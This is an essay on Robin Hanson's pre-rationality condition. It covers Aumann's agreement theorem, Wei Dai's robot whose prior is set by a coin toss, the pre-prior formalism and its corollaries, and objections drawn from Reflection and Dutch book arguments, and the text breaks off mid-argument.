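# Pre-rationality: can agents whose priors were set by chance agree on beliefs without communicating?

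## Priors, disagreement and the coin that picks a prior

Pre-rationality is a proposed standard of rational belief about the origin of an agent's prior, the probabilities the agent starts from before it has any evidence. Chance may partly determine a prior, for example through a gene or a programmer's whim. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) argued that a rational agent cannot admit this and still keep beliefs that chance alone explains. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned how an agent could come to agree with the version of itself that would have held different beliefs if chance had set its prior differently. Only one of the two versions exists, so they cannot communicate.

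Pre-rationality is a topic in epistemology and decision theory. It grew out of a debate among economists about whether rational people with the same evidence can disagree.

### Probabilities, utilities and choices

Economists usually model a rational agent as a Bayesian. The model starts with a list of possible states of the world, each specified in enough detail to settle every question of interest. The agent's prior gives each state a probability. When evidence rules out some states, the agent updates by scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The resulting probabilities are the agent's posterior. The prior itself never changes, so the agent's beliefs change only when its information changes.

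The model links beliefs to actions through a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cover her hay overnight. Her prior probability of rain is 0.3. Leaving the hay uncovered gives her a utility of 10 if the night is dry and 0 if it rains. Covering it gives her 6 either way, after accounting for the labour. Leaving it uncovered has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is better than 6. Then she sees the barometer fall, which she thinks happens before 80% of wet nights and 20% of dry ones. Her prior probability of a falling barometer and rain was therefore 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and of a falling barometer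 and a dry night 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Her probability of rain is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Leaving the hay uncovered now has an expected utility of only about 3.7, so she covers it.

Her preferences, meaning how she ranks the actions open to her, depend on both her prior and her utility function. If a neighbour who never looks at a barometer also covers his hay, we can't tell from that alone whether his prior or his utility function differs from hers. He might have given rain a probability of 0.5, which makes uncovered hay worth 5. Or he might have given rain 0.3, as she did, but dreaded spoiled hay so much that he rated it at −10, which makes uncovered hay worth 7 − 3 = 4.

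This matters because theorists often do start from observed choices. Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, explains that the usual procedure is to take a person's preferences as given, require them to be consistent, and then show that the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with some prior and some utility function. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson concedes that one can rescale probabilities and utilities against each other without changing any decision. He replies that people mean different things when they call an event unlikely and when they say they care little about its consequences, so theorists cannot rescale the numbers however they like.

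### Aumann's theorem

The best-known result about rational disagreement is a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The two may have quite different evidence, and neither needs to know the other's.

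Aumann's four-state example shows why the endless chain is necessary. The states a, b, c and d are equally likely. Alice can tell only whether the true state is in {a, b} or {c, d}. Bob can tell only whether it is d. The event they care about happens in a and d.

| True state | Does the event happen? | States Alice thinks possible | Alice's probability | States Bob thinks possible | Bob's probability |
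|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| b | no | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| c | no | c, d | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| d | yes | c, d | 1/2 | d | 1 |

Suppose the true state is a. Alice's opinion is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's opinion, because it is 1/3 in both of the states she thinks possible. Bob knows hers, because it is 1/2 in every state. Their disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob's opinion is not common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be c, and in c Alice would not know whether his opinion was 1/3 or 1.

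Alice and Bob can resolve their disagreement by talking. Bob announces 1/3. Alice already knew his probability, but the announcement makes it public that the state is not d. If the state were c, Alice could now work that out, and her probability would fall to 0. Instead she repeats 1/2, so Bob learns that the state is not c and moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short (Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place). Let K be the narrowest event that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's posterior for the disputed event must be the same in every situation she might be in within K, or it would not be common knowledge. Under her prior, the probability of the disputed event given K is an average of those posteriors, so it has the same value. The same reasoning applies to Bob. If they share a prior, the disputed event has only one probability given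 K, so their posteriors must be equal. If they have different priors, each prior gives its own probability, and the argument gives no reason for the two to be equal.

The theorem's force therefore depends on the common prior, meaning one prior shared by everyone in the model. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect her reply to move his estimate to 90% on average. Few people expect this when they argue with a friend.

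Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior need to exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits to come within a margin ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. He had suspected that people disagree in practice, though theory predicts agreement, because reaching agreement would take too long a conversation. His result ruled out that explanation, and he concluded that we should look instead at where differences in priors come from.

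### Should everyone have the same prior?

Aumann took the assumption of equal priors from John Harsanyi, another game theorist, who had argued in 1968 that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. On this view, people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann rightly observed that this principle is equivalent to assuming equal priors. It therefore cannot do much to persuade anyone who doubts that priors must be equal, because they will doubt the principle for the same reason.

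Aumann also admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He did not think this settled the matter, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias in handling evidence. He added that trying to reconcile two people's probabilities makes sense if they are in effect exchanging information, but not if the differences between their priors are innate.

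In 1987 Aumann built the common prior into a model of games and claimed that Bayesian rationality leads players to a correlated equilibrium. This is roughly a pattern of play in which each player responds as well as possible to private information that may be correlated with the other players' information. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, notes that the claim depends on the common prior and calls that assumption controversial. Faruk Gul published a critique of Aumann's view in 1998, and Aumann replied the same year. According to Hanson, Aumann's side holds that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, since rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, while Gul and Stephen Morris do not find this compelling.

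The standard theory of expected utility, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives a utility function and a set of probabilities separately for each person. Morris (1995), sceptical of common priors, asked why economists were happy to let utilities be personal but not probabilities. He seems right to the extent that nothing in Savage's theory requires two people to share a prior. But some further consideration might require it, and a defender of common priors can say that probabilities are about the world in a way that tastes are not.

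There is also some doubt about how much the common-prior assumption matters and what a prior is. In *Approximately Common Priors*, Lipman (1995) showed that the assumption is essentially irrelevant to a large class of results, those that concern what is true at a single state and use only finitely many levels of belief about belief. This class excludes Aumann's theorem, which needs all the levels. In the published version, Lipman (2003) remarks that the possible worlds in such models, other than the actual one, are fictitious constructs that serve to clarify the actual one. On that reading, a person's "prior" may be a device for describing present beliefs that no one ever had to hold, so it would be slightly odd to ask where it came from.

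Aaronson asks what could cause two people to have different priors. Perhaps they had different friends or different kindergarten teachers. But before they met those teachers they had, by assumption, the same prior, so the apparent difference in priors is a difference in experience. This step is a bit quick, because it treats everything a teacher did to a child as evidence that the child updated on, and some of it was surely not evidence of anything. In any case, the search for earlier causes has to stop at conception, where the remaining candidate is DNA. Aaronson then asks how confident a person should be in an opinion after learning that different genes would have produced the opposite one. He adds that, for all anyone knows, an accident at birth might have switched their prior with someone else's.

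### The siblings and the robot

Hanson's main illustration starts from the same place. Suppose that a single gene made people optimists or pessimists, and that your mother carried the optimistic form and your father the pessimistic one. You and your sister each had an even chance of inheriting either form, independently of the other. You came out an optimist and she came out a pessimist, and you both know which form each of you inherited. Hanson suggests that it might be irrational for you to be more optimistic than your sister merely because of a genetic lottery. Comparing notes in Aumann's manner will not help the two of you agree, since neither of you has evidence that the other lacks.

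Wei Dai reduced this to a case with two coins, in which a prior clearly exists because a programmer writes it down. The programmer is building a robot whose only opinion will be about whether coin A will land heads in a later toss. To choose the robot's prior, the programmer tosses a second coin, B. If B lands heads, the robot gets the optimistic prior O, which gives heads on A a probability of 0.6. If B lands tails, it gets the pessimistic prior P, which gives heads on A a probability of 0.4. The two tosses are independent. The robot knows all of this because the programmer has told it.

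Suppose B lands heads, so that the robot has prior O. Its counterfactual version is the robot as it would have been had B landed tails. If each version sets aside what it knows about how B landed, and treats B as a fair coin, they assign these probabilities:

| Outcome | Robot with prior O | Robot with prior P |
|---|---|---|
| B heads, A heads | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B heads, A tails | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B tails, A heads | 0.30 | 0.20 |
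| B tails, A tails | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Both columns assign the same probabilities to how the robot got its prior, with B equally likely to land heads or tails and independent of A. They differ only in the probability of heads on A. Ordinary updating on how B landed doesn't change the robot's belief about A. Among the outcomes where B lands heads, the O column gives heads on A a probability of 0.30 / 0.50, which is still 0.6.

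This disagreement affects how the robot bets. Suppose it can buy a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if A lands heads, and that it values money in proportion to the amount. With prior O it expects to gain 0.1 and buys the ticket, but with prior P it would expect to lose 0.1 and refuse. So whether the robot bets on coin A depends entirely on coin B, which it regards as irrelevant to coin A.

The particular numbers don't matter. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, uses 2/3 and 1/3 when he retells the story in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. He also explains why people with no interest in robots might care about the outcome. If Hanson is right, there is a strong reason to accept the common prior assumption, and much of the case for deferring to people who disagree with you depends on that assumption.

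The robot is worse off than the siblings in one respect. The siblings can talk to each other, but the robot can't talk to the one with prior P, which was never built because coin B landed the other way.

Hanson's condition requires an agent's prior to match what an imagined earlier self would believe on learning which priors the agent and others had received. The robot does not obviously meet this condition, so it may have to give up its 0.6. If it should, could its two versions settle on the same new belief without any contact? Or would it be enough for each version to keep its own prior and coordinate with the other by following whatever rule would have looked best before the programmer tossed coin B?

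## The pre-rationality condition and what follows from it

Learning how you acquired a belief can give you reason to abandon it. Suppose you are strongly convinced that fleas sing, and you then learn that an experimenter physically altered your brain to give you odd beliefs. Hanson, citing the philosopher William Talbott, says you might well think it irrational to keep believing this. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he likewise says that if someone had stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back.

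Hanson wanted a general rule for such cases. The rule has to connect an agent's prior with the agent's beliefs about where that prior came from, so the agent needs probabilities for the priors it might have received. The standard model cannot represent these probabilities.

### Why every prior is common knowledge

In the standard model, an agent's prior is the same in every state. If the coin-set robot has prior O and the only two states are "A lands heads" and "A lands tails", then "the robot has prior O" is true in both. An agent knows anything that is true in all the states it considers possible, so the robot knows that it has prior O. Every other agent in the model also knows this, knows that the robot knows it, and so on. No agent can therefore be uncertain about anyone's prior, and the robot can't assign a probability of 0.5 to having received P.

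This assumption is built into the notation, and the usual arguments for common priors do not support it. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objects to it in connection with Aumann's theorem. The principle that only information should make people's beliefs differ shows at most that rational agents share a prior, not that they have common knowledge of which prior it is. Lederman therefore uses models in which each state specifies each person's prior. He shows that two people in such a model can share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, and still disagree.

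Hanson also needs priors to vary, but he achieves this differently, by leaving the standard model as it is and putting many copies of it inside a larger one.

### The larger model

The larger model consists of pre-states. Each pre-state combines an ordinary state with a prior for each agent. With one robot, two ways for coin A to land and two possible priors, there are four pre-states. In this model, an ordinary event such as "A lands heads" includes every pre-state in which A lands heads, whatever the priors.

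The pre-states fall into blocks, one for each assignment of priors. Each block is an ordinary model in which the assignment is fixed, everyone knows it, and each agent has its usual probabilities. Hanson defines an extended prior, p̃, which copies an agent's ordinary prior into the matching block. The extended prior gives heads on A a probability of 0.6 in the block where the robot has O and 0.4 in the block where it has P.

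So far, each agent is confined to one block and knows which one, so it can't be uncertain about anyone's prior. Hanson therefore adds a pre-agent for each agent. The pre-agent has beliefs at an earlier time, when the agent has none, and doesn't yet know which priors it and the others will get. Its probabilities over the pre-states are called the pre-prior, written q. The pre-agent need not have existed. It represents what the agent considers reasonable to believe about the processes that produced everyone's priors, setting aside what the agent knows about how they turned out.

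At some point the pre-agent learns the assignment of priors. It then has the same information as the agent, and Hanson requires the two to have the same beliefs. With n agents, the condition for agent i is

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

for every ordinary event E. The left side is the pre-agent's probability for E once it has learned everyone's prior. The right side is the probability that the agent's own prior gives to E. This is the pre-rationality condition. Wei Dai, in *reflections on prerationality*, puts it as a demand to reason like a pre-agent that learned its prior assignment as information, instead of taking the prior as given.

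The pre-prior is easy to confuse with the extended prior. Dai confused them in his notation when he first worked through the robot example, and a reader pointed out that the pre-prior is q. The extended prior agrees with the agent's prior by definition, so if it were also the pre-prior, every agent would automatically satisfy the pre-rationality condition.

Hanson does not assume that different agents have the same pre-prior. Each equation requires only that one agent's prior be consistent with that agent's own pre-prior, and none directly compares two agents. Hanson can therefore present the argument as new, since Harsanyi's principle directly compares different people's beliefs.

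A single pre-prior has to satisfy the equation for every assignment of priors that the pre-agent thinks possible, including those that didn't happen. This is the main reason the condition is restrictive. If the equation had to hold only for the prior the robot actually received, the robot could easily satisfy it.

### Two theorems and two corollaries

Hanson's results all follow from the fact that the left side of the equation contains everyone's prior, while the right side contains only the agent's own.

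Suppose there are two agents, and pre-agent 1 learns its own prior p₁ but not the other agent's prior p₂. Its probability for E is then an average of the values q₁(E | p₁, p₂), one for each p₂ that it thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. By the condition, every one of those values is p₁(E), so the average is too:

q₁(E | p₁) = p₁(E).

By Hanson's Theorem 2, the pre-agent treats news of its own prior as completely trustworthy information about the world. If it learns that its prior will assign rain a probability of 0.6, it assigns rain a probability of 0.6 itself. Hanson says such a prior "tracks truth".

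If pre-agent 1 then learns p₂ as well, its probability for E is still p₁(E). Theorem 1 generalizes this. In an agent's pre-prior, once the agent's own prior is known, every ordinary event is independent of everyone else's prior. Independence is symmetric, so if the pre-agent knows its own prior, learning whether it rained would not help it guess anyone else's.

The two corollaries turn these results into tests. Let R and S be two priors that an agent might have received.

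Corollary 1 is that if q₁(E | p₁ = R) equals q₁(E | p₁ = S), then R(E) equals S(E). This follows directly from Theorem 2, by which the first quantity equals R(E) and the second equals S(E). An agent may therefore think "I could have had a different opinion about E" only if it also thinks that E would have been more or less likely in those circumstances.

Corollary 2 is about exchanging priors with someone else. If

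q₁(E | p₁ = R, p₂ = S) = q₁(E | p₁ = S, p₂ = R),

then again R(E) equals S(E), because the condition makes the left side R(E) and the right side S(E). So if you think that rain is just as likely whether you have your prior and your neighbour has hers, or the two of you have each other's, then your priors must give rain the same probability.

Hanson adds a version of Corollary 2 that is easier to apply. Scientific theories of where beliefs come from usually give the probability that people get certain priors in a given kind of world, while the corollary uses the probability of that kind of world given the priors. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The odds on E after learning an assignment of priors are the odds on E beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that assignment if E is true and divided by its probability if E is false. If the swapped assignment is as likely as the original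 when E is true, and also as likely when E is false, then both assignments lead to the same odds on E, and the two priors must agree about E.

### The coin-set robot

For the robot, the condition comes to two equations:

- q(A heads | O) = 0.6
- q(A heads | P) = 0.4

Coin B is fair, so the robot had an even chance of getting either prior. That settles the whole pre-prior:

| | A heads | A tails |
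|---|---|---|
| B heads (the robot gets O) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B tails (the robot gets P) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Under these numbers, the two coins are correlated. The probability that coin B lands heads given that coin A does is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Someone who believed this and saw coin A land heads would have a reason to bet that coin B had too.

But the robot knows that the tosses are independent, so learning how B landed can't change the probability of heads on A. This means q(A heads | O) and q(A heads | P) must be equal. The equation for O requires 0.6 and the equation for P requires 0.4, so the robot can't satisfy both, and choosing 0.5 would satisfy neither. Biasing coin B wouldn't help, as long as each prior had some chance of being chosen.

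So the coin-set robot is not pre-rational, and choosing a different pre-prior would not make it so unless the robot stopped believing what it knows about the coins. A robot that got O because the programmer had always been certain to install it would be pre-rational, even though it would hold the same opinion about coin A with no better evidence. The coin-set robot fails the condition only because of the prior it would have had if coin B had landed tails.

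### Two robots with a coin each

Now suppose the programmer builds two robots and tosses a separate fair coin for each. Coin B₁ sets the first robot's prior and coin B₂ sets the second's, with heads giving O and tails giving P as before. There are four equally likely results. If both robots are to be pre-rational, their pre-agents must have these beliefs about coin A:

| B₁ | B₂ | Robot 1's prior | Robot 2's prior | Pre-agent 1's probability of heads on A | Pre-agent 2's probability of heads on A |
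|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | O | O | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| heads | tails | O | P | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| tails | heads | P | O | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| tails | tails | P | P | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Pre-agent 1's probabilities depend on coin B₁ but not on coin B₂. If pre-agent 1 learned only that coin A landed heads, it would raise its probability that B₁ landed heads from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave its probability for B₂ at 0.5. Pre-agent 2 would raise its probability of heads to 0.6 for B₂ and leave it at 0.5 for B₁. Each robot therefore has to believe its own coin was connected with coin A and the other robot's coin was not.

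This is an origin dispute, a disagreement about the processes that gave the agents their priors. It can persist even though both pre-agents think that B₁ and B₂ are fair and independent, and both give heads on A a probability of 0.5 before they learn anything. So both start by giving a probability of 0.25 to B₁ landing heads and B₂ landing tails. But on learning that A landed heads, pre-agent 1 would raise this to 0.30, and pre-agent 2 would lower it to 0.20.

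Learning that E happened multiplies a pre-agent's probability for an assignment of priors by pᵢ(E) / qᵢ(E). So if two pre-agents start with the same probability for E, and agree on the factor by which E would change the chance of the assignment that actually occurred, their agents' priors must give E the same probability. Hanson (2001) announced a roughly similar result in *Why Common Priors*, an abstract he posted to a mailing list. His result is about Bayesians who agree on how much an event changes their chances of getting the same or different priors.

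The same abstract also makes a simpler claim that is too strong if read literally. It says two Bayesians must have the same prior if they think the causal process was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. Both pre-agents in the table satisfy the pre-rationality condition and think that "O for robot 1 and P for robot 2" was as likely as the reverse, yet O and P are different priors. The pre-agents don't think the two assignments are equally likely once coin A's result is given. For pre-agent 1, the assignments have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 if A lands heads, and 0.20 and 0.30 if A lands tails. The 2006 paper's precise version of the claim requires the assignments to be equally likely both when the event happens and when it doesn't.

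Other agents' priors can still be informative under Theorem 1. Suppose the programmer rigs the two B coins so that they match 80% of the time, though each is still fair. If pre-agent 1 learns only that robot 2 got O, it gives itself an 80% chance of getting O too, so its probability of heads on A becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If it then learns that it did get O, that probability rises to 0.6, and robot 2's prior no longer matters. In Hanson's terms, another agent's prior can track the truth only to the extent that it varies with one's own.

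If the coins match every time, the robots always have the same prior and have nothing to dispute. They still fail the condition if they think that coin A is independent of the coins that chose their shared prior, since Corollary 1 applies to each of them separately. A common prior is therefore not enough to make agents pre-rational. It must also not have depended on anything they regard as irrelevant to its subject. Hanson calls common priors the obvious and easy way to avoid believing that one's own prior had a special origin. This is right for disputes between agents, but a common prior would not help two robots whose shared opinion came from a single irrelevant coin.

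### The astronomers

In Hanson's own example, one astronomer thinks the universe is open and infinite, and another thinks it is closed and finite. They know the same cosmological data and are trying to be good Bayesians, so they attribute their disagreement to different priors about the size of the universe.

Suppose the first astronomer's prior gives a closed universe a probability of 0.3 and the second's gives it 0.7. If the first astronomer is pre-rational, she can't believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors regardless of the size of the universe, because by Corollary 2 that belief would require 0.3 and 0.7 to be equal. She has to think that she would have leaned towards a closed universe only in situations where a closed universe was more likely. She must also think that her colleague's prior is connected with the universe in this way only through any connection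 it has with hers. If he is also pre-rational, he has to think the same about his own prior and hers.

An astronomer can coherently believe that her prior came from a process sensitive to the size of the universe and that her colleague's did not. If she sincerely believes both, she can satisfy the pre-rationality condition and still disagree with him. But it is hard to find a process that fits this description. Ordinary inheritance works the same way for both astronomers, and the chance combination of their parents' genes has nothing to do with cosmology.

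### Proof and assumption

Hanson says that his mathematical results follow trivially from the pre-rationality condition. If a pre-rational agent's prior for E differs from another agent's, it must believe that E would have had a different probability if the two priors had been exchanged. This assumes that the agent thinks the exchange was possible, because otherwise the probability of E conditional on the exchange is undefined. If two pre-rational agents agree on how likely E is given the priors that everyone actually received, then they have the same prior for E, because each agent's prior for E equals that shared probability.

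Hanson offers pre-rationality as a simple and plausible constraint, but he does not prove that rational agents must satisfy it. Whether a rational agent could reject it is a separate dispute. He assumes that it makes sense to give an agent a single pre-prior covering all the priors it might have had, but not that anyone intelligent designed the agent. When Dai linked pre-rationality to having a rational creator, Hanson replied that he saw no close connection, and that the point was to take account of the information in how one was created.

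The theorems support a conclusion about people only with an added factual premise, that people's priors come from processes that treat them alike and are unrelated to most of what they disagree about. Someone who rejects this premise can keep an unusual prior, along with an unusual theory of how they got it, without contradicting the theorems. Hanson concludes only that it seems hard to attribute most human disagreements to rational differences in priors.

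### Genes, upbringing and background information

Hanson's evidence for the factual premise comes mainly from genetics, which raises a technical problem. We learned about genetics during our lives, but the pre-agent has its beliefs before we have learned anything, so it is unclear how its beliefs about inheritance can depend on genetics.

The solution is to let the pre-agent learn the biology too. Let G be the background information on which we base our beliefs about where priors come from. (Hanson calls it B, but here that letter already names a coin.) Apply the pre-rationality condition to the event "E and G", apply it again to G alone, and divide the first equation by the second. The result is

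qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, G) = pᵢ(E | G).

All the theorems and corollaries then hold as before, provided that we compare beliefs after conditioning on G.

In the example of the optimistic and pessimistic siblings, let E be the event that next year's harvest is good, and let G include Mendel's rules of inheritance. Under those rules, the siblings' genes have nothing to do with the harvest, so the actual assignment of genes had a probability of 1/4 whether the harvest will be good or bad, and so did the assignment with their genes exchanged. By Corollary 2, their priors must therefore give E the same probability once they have taken G into account. If both siblings accept Mendel's rules and one still expects a better harvest only because of the gene, they are not both pre-rational.

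Two agents can agree given G, as the corollary requires, and still have different priors. Suppose that before learning any genetics the optimist gives a good harvest a probability of 0.6 and the pessimist gives it 0.4, but that each would move to 0.5 on learning where their attitudes came from. Each could even satisfy the original condition, if their pre-agents thought that genes tracked harvests in worlds where Mendel's rules were false. The coin-set robot is different because it has already learned about coin B, and its probability stayed at 0.6. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* therefore interprets pre-rationality as something an agent might reach by learning about its origins, and objects that Hanson does not explain what a prior must be like for that learning to have the right effect.

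Hanson cites a twin study by Olson and colleagues, *The Heritability of Attitudes* (2001), to support the claim that genes influence general attitudes such as optimism, and acknowledges that other researchers disagree. His argument doesn't depend on who is right. If genes don't affect priors, they can't explain why two people's priors differ, and those people will have to look for another origin of the difference.

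Hanson treats genetic differences between whole species differently. He suggests that you might believe humans would have evolved to be more pessimistic in harsher environments. The typical human level of pessimism would then partly reflect how much reason there is to be pessimistic. So he allows that a prior may depend on the attitudes typical of one's species without violating the condition. But this can't justify different priors within a species, since its members share the same evolutionary history. It also leaves open whether an unusually cheerful person has a reason to move towards the human average.

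People might also get their priors from their upbringing, perhaps by copying the adults they see as children. Hanson has no rule as exact as Mendel's for this case. He says standard theories of such copying offer little support for the idea that some children are better than others at picking out the attitudes that best track the truth. This lack of support is a weaker basis for an argument than the known symmetry between siblings that the genetic argument can use.

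Hanson answers the objection that some children are more perceptive by noting that a child who learns more from the same adults has more information, which the model keeps separate from priors. Two people who share a prior and differ only in their information can resolve the difference by talking, as Alice and Bob did.

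## Is an agent that breaks the condition irrational?

The coin-set robot obeys every standard rule for a Bayesian and breaks only the pre-rationality condition.

Suppose coin B lands heads. The robot, now with prior O, writes down a pre-prior that seems reasonable to it, in which coin B is fair, coin A lands heads with probability 0.6, and the two tosses are independent. Dai began with this pre-prior when he worked through the example. It gives coin A a 0.6 probability of heads whichever prior the robot gets, so it matches O and conflicts only with P. Anyone who calls the robot irrational on these grounds is faulting it for disagreeing with the prior it would have had if coin B had landed tails.

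### Hanson's repair

Hanson replied to Dai that an agent that finds it has broken a constraint should adopt the beliefs it would have had without the error. If the pre-prior is reasonable, the agent should change its prior to whatever the pre-prior prescribes. Dai answered that this doesn't work for the robot, because it looks up q(A heads | O) and finds 0.6, which is what it already believes.

Hanson had added that the robot should treat "P" as just a label. On that reading, the pre-prior gives heads 0.6 under either label, so it also prescribes 0.6 for the other version. But a robot with prior P would not use this pre-prior. It would write its own in the same way, with 0.4 for heads. Each version's pre-prior therefore prescribes the prior that version already has, and each concludes that the other's prior needs correcting.

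The repair would work if both versions of the robot started from the same pre-prior. If that pre-prior gave coin A a 0.5 probability of heads however coin B landed, each version would condition on its own coin B result and adopt 0.5. But the robot's only opinion is about coin A, and coin B set that opinion, so the robot has no obvious source for the 0.5.

The robot could also easily satisfy the condition by coming to believe something false about the coins or the programmer. So breaking the condition can't be worse than every way of satisfying it. The violation shows that the robot's beliefs about the coins don't fit with the pair of priors it might have received, but not which of these should change.

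### Treating your prior as an expert

The condition resembles a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and called Reflection. If C is your present probability function, Reflection requires

C(E | my later probability for E will be x) = x.

It follows that your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. For example, the farmer gave the barometer a 0.38 chance of falling, which would raise her probability of rain to 0.63, and a 0.62 chance of not falling, which would lower it to about 0.10. The weighted average is 0.3, her original probability.

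Hanson's Theorem 2 has the same form, with the pre-agent as the earlier self and the agent as the later one. Both are cases of deferring to an expert. You treat a forecaster as an expert on rain if, on learning only that she gives rain a probability of 0.7, you would give it 0.7 yourself. This makes sense if her forecasts vary with the weather in the right way, but not if she gets them by spinning a wheel. Pre-rationality requires the pre-agent to treat its future prior as an expert and, by Theorem 1, to treat everyone else's prior as adding nothing to that expert's opinion. The robot's pre-agent would therefore have to treat coin B as an expert.

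Reflection holds for anyone who expects to change their mind only by updating on evidence, so its critics look at other ways of changing one's mind. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen imagined someone who has just taken a drug that will soon make them confident that they can fly. Under Reflection, this person should be confident of it now, which is absurd. Talbott, whose singing-fleas example Hanson borrowed, also published counterexamples that year. Most philosophers now agree that Reflection is not a general requirement of rationality.

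I think these cases fall short of refuting Hanson, because the fault in the drug case lies with the later belief. Van Fraassen's principle requires the earlier self to defer to the later one, and the sober person is right not to. Hanson uses nearly the same equation to criticise the later self. A pre-agent that knew about coin B would likewise be right not to defer to 0.6, and that counts against the 0.6. The robot is like the person an hour after taking the drug, who feels sure of being able to fly but remembers swallowing the pill.

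The comparison fails on the question of what to believe next, because the robot never had an earlier opinion about coin A to go back to. The person who took the drug had a sober opinion to return to, and so did the victim of the brain probe in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, who would want to reverse the change.

Even when there is an earlier prior, people don't always want it back. One reader of Hanson's essay imagined that last week your prior made you certain of a god who gives people good priors, and that something has since changed it to your present one. An atheist who learned this would probably not want the old prior back. We judge a change in our beliefs partly by what we believe now, and when the robot does this, it finds that P is too low.

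### Riana and Sally

Another reader gave Dai an example in which it seems right to judge by one's present prior. A lottery with three-digit tickets distributes kits for building an AI. Riana wins a kit and builds an AI that assigns any lottery ticket a 1/1000 probability of winning. If the draw had gone differently, the kit would have gone to Sally, who thinks her own tickets are especially lucky. Her AI would have assigned her next ticket a 1/10 probability of winning.

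To be pre-rational, Riana's machine would need a pre-prior on which Sally's next ticket has a 1/1000 chance if Riana won the kit and a 1/10 chance if Sally did. But the machine knows that the first draw has no effect on the next one, so it breaks the condition, just as the coin-set robot does. Yet it seems sensible for Riana's machine to conclude that Sally's machine would have been wrong. The same reader thought that if he had been born in the Dark Ages he would have held many worse opinions, and asked whether this meant he wasn't pre-rational with respect to his birth date.

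Dai thought that Riana's machine was not pre-rational, and pointed out that Hanson had not defined what it would mean to be pre-rational with respect to one thing and not another. Hanson accepted that someone who reasonably believes a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs is not pre-rational as he defined it. He said his main purpose was narrower: to show that people who are not crazy, and who share the belief that none of them is, do not agree to disagree. People often reply that such people can reasonably have different priors, and he tried to rebut that reply in his paper.

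This is a large concession, because if Riana's machine breaks the condition and is still rational, breaking the condition is not enough to make an agent irrational. A more defensible version of the condition would cover only alternative priors that the agent has no independent reason to think defective.

Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* contains a possible way to draw that line. It observes that when a situation has natural chances, economists usually assume that every agent's prior agrees with them. A lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner has such chances, so Sally's machine would violate that usual assumption however it got its prior. Dai's example works only if coin A is different. If the robot knew that coin A was fair, 0.6 and 0.4 would both be wrong for ordinary reasons, so we should imagine that coin A may be bent and that the robot has no idea which way.

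Riana's machine can then defend its opinion by counting tickets. The robot with prior O can only point out that O and P give different probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6. It must believe it was lucky that a coin unrelated to the subject gave it the better opinion. Riana's machine also believes it was lucky, but it can give a reason for thinking so, and the robot can't. The real objection to the robot therefore seems to me to be that its beliefs are arbitrary, since they aren't contradictory.

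Dai suggested instead that, in the Dark Ages case, the medieval version of you might agree that the present one is more rational, much as you might expect your future self to be more rational than you are. Sally's machine would not agree that Riana's was better. But as a general test this is too lenient, because Sally's machine could escape criticism just by refusing to agree.

Restricting the condition also makes it less useful in ordinary disputes. The astronomer who favours an open universe may say that her theory is simpler and that her colleague's prior is defective because it doesn't take this into account. He may reject her idea of simplicity. Each would then claim an independent reason for dismissing the other's prior, and the restricted condition would give no way to decide whose claim is good.

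### Can a bookmaker exploit the robot?

One reader of Dai's post went further and wrote that an agent whose prior and pre-prior don't fit together has inconsistent beliefs and is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, explains that an argument of this type has to show that a clever bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can lead the agent into a guaranteed loss.

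No bookmaker can do this to the robot with bets on coin A. With prior O, the robot will pay up to 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, and up to 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails. If a bookmaker sells it both, he collects at most 1 and pays out exactly 1. The same is true with prior P, because 0.4 and 0.6 also sum to 1.

To find a sure loss, we have to add up the bets of both versions. Suppose the bookmaker offers heads tickets and tails tickets at 0.59 each to whichever robot the programmer builds. A robot with prior O buys only the heads ticket, and a robot with prior P buys only the tails ticket. The bookmaker doesn't need to know how coin B landed. The robot's gains are:

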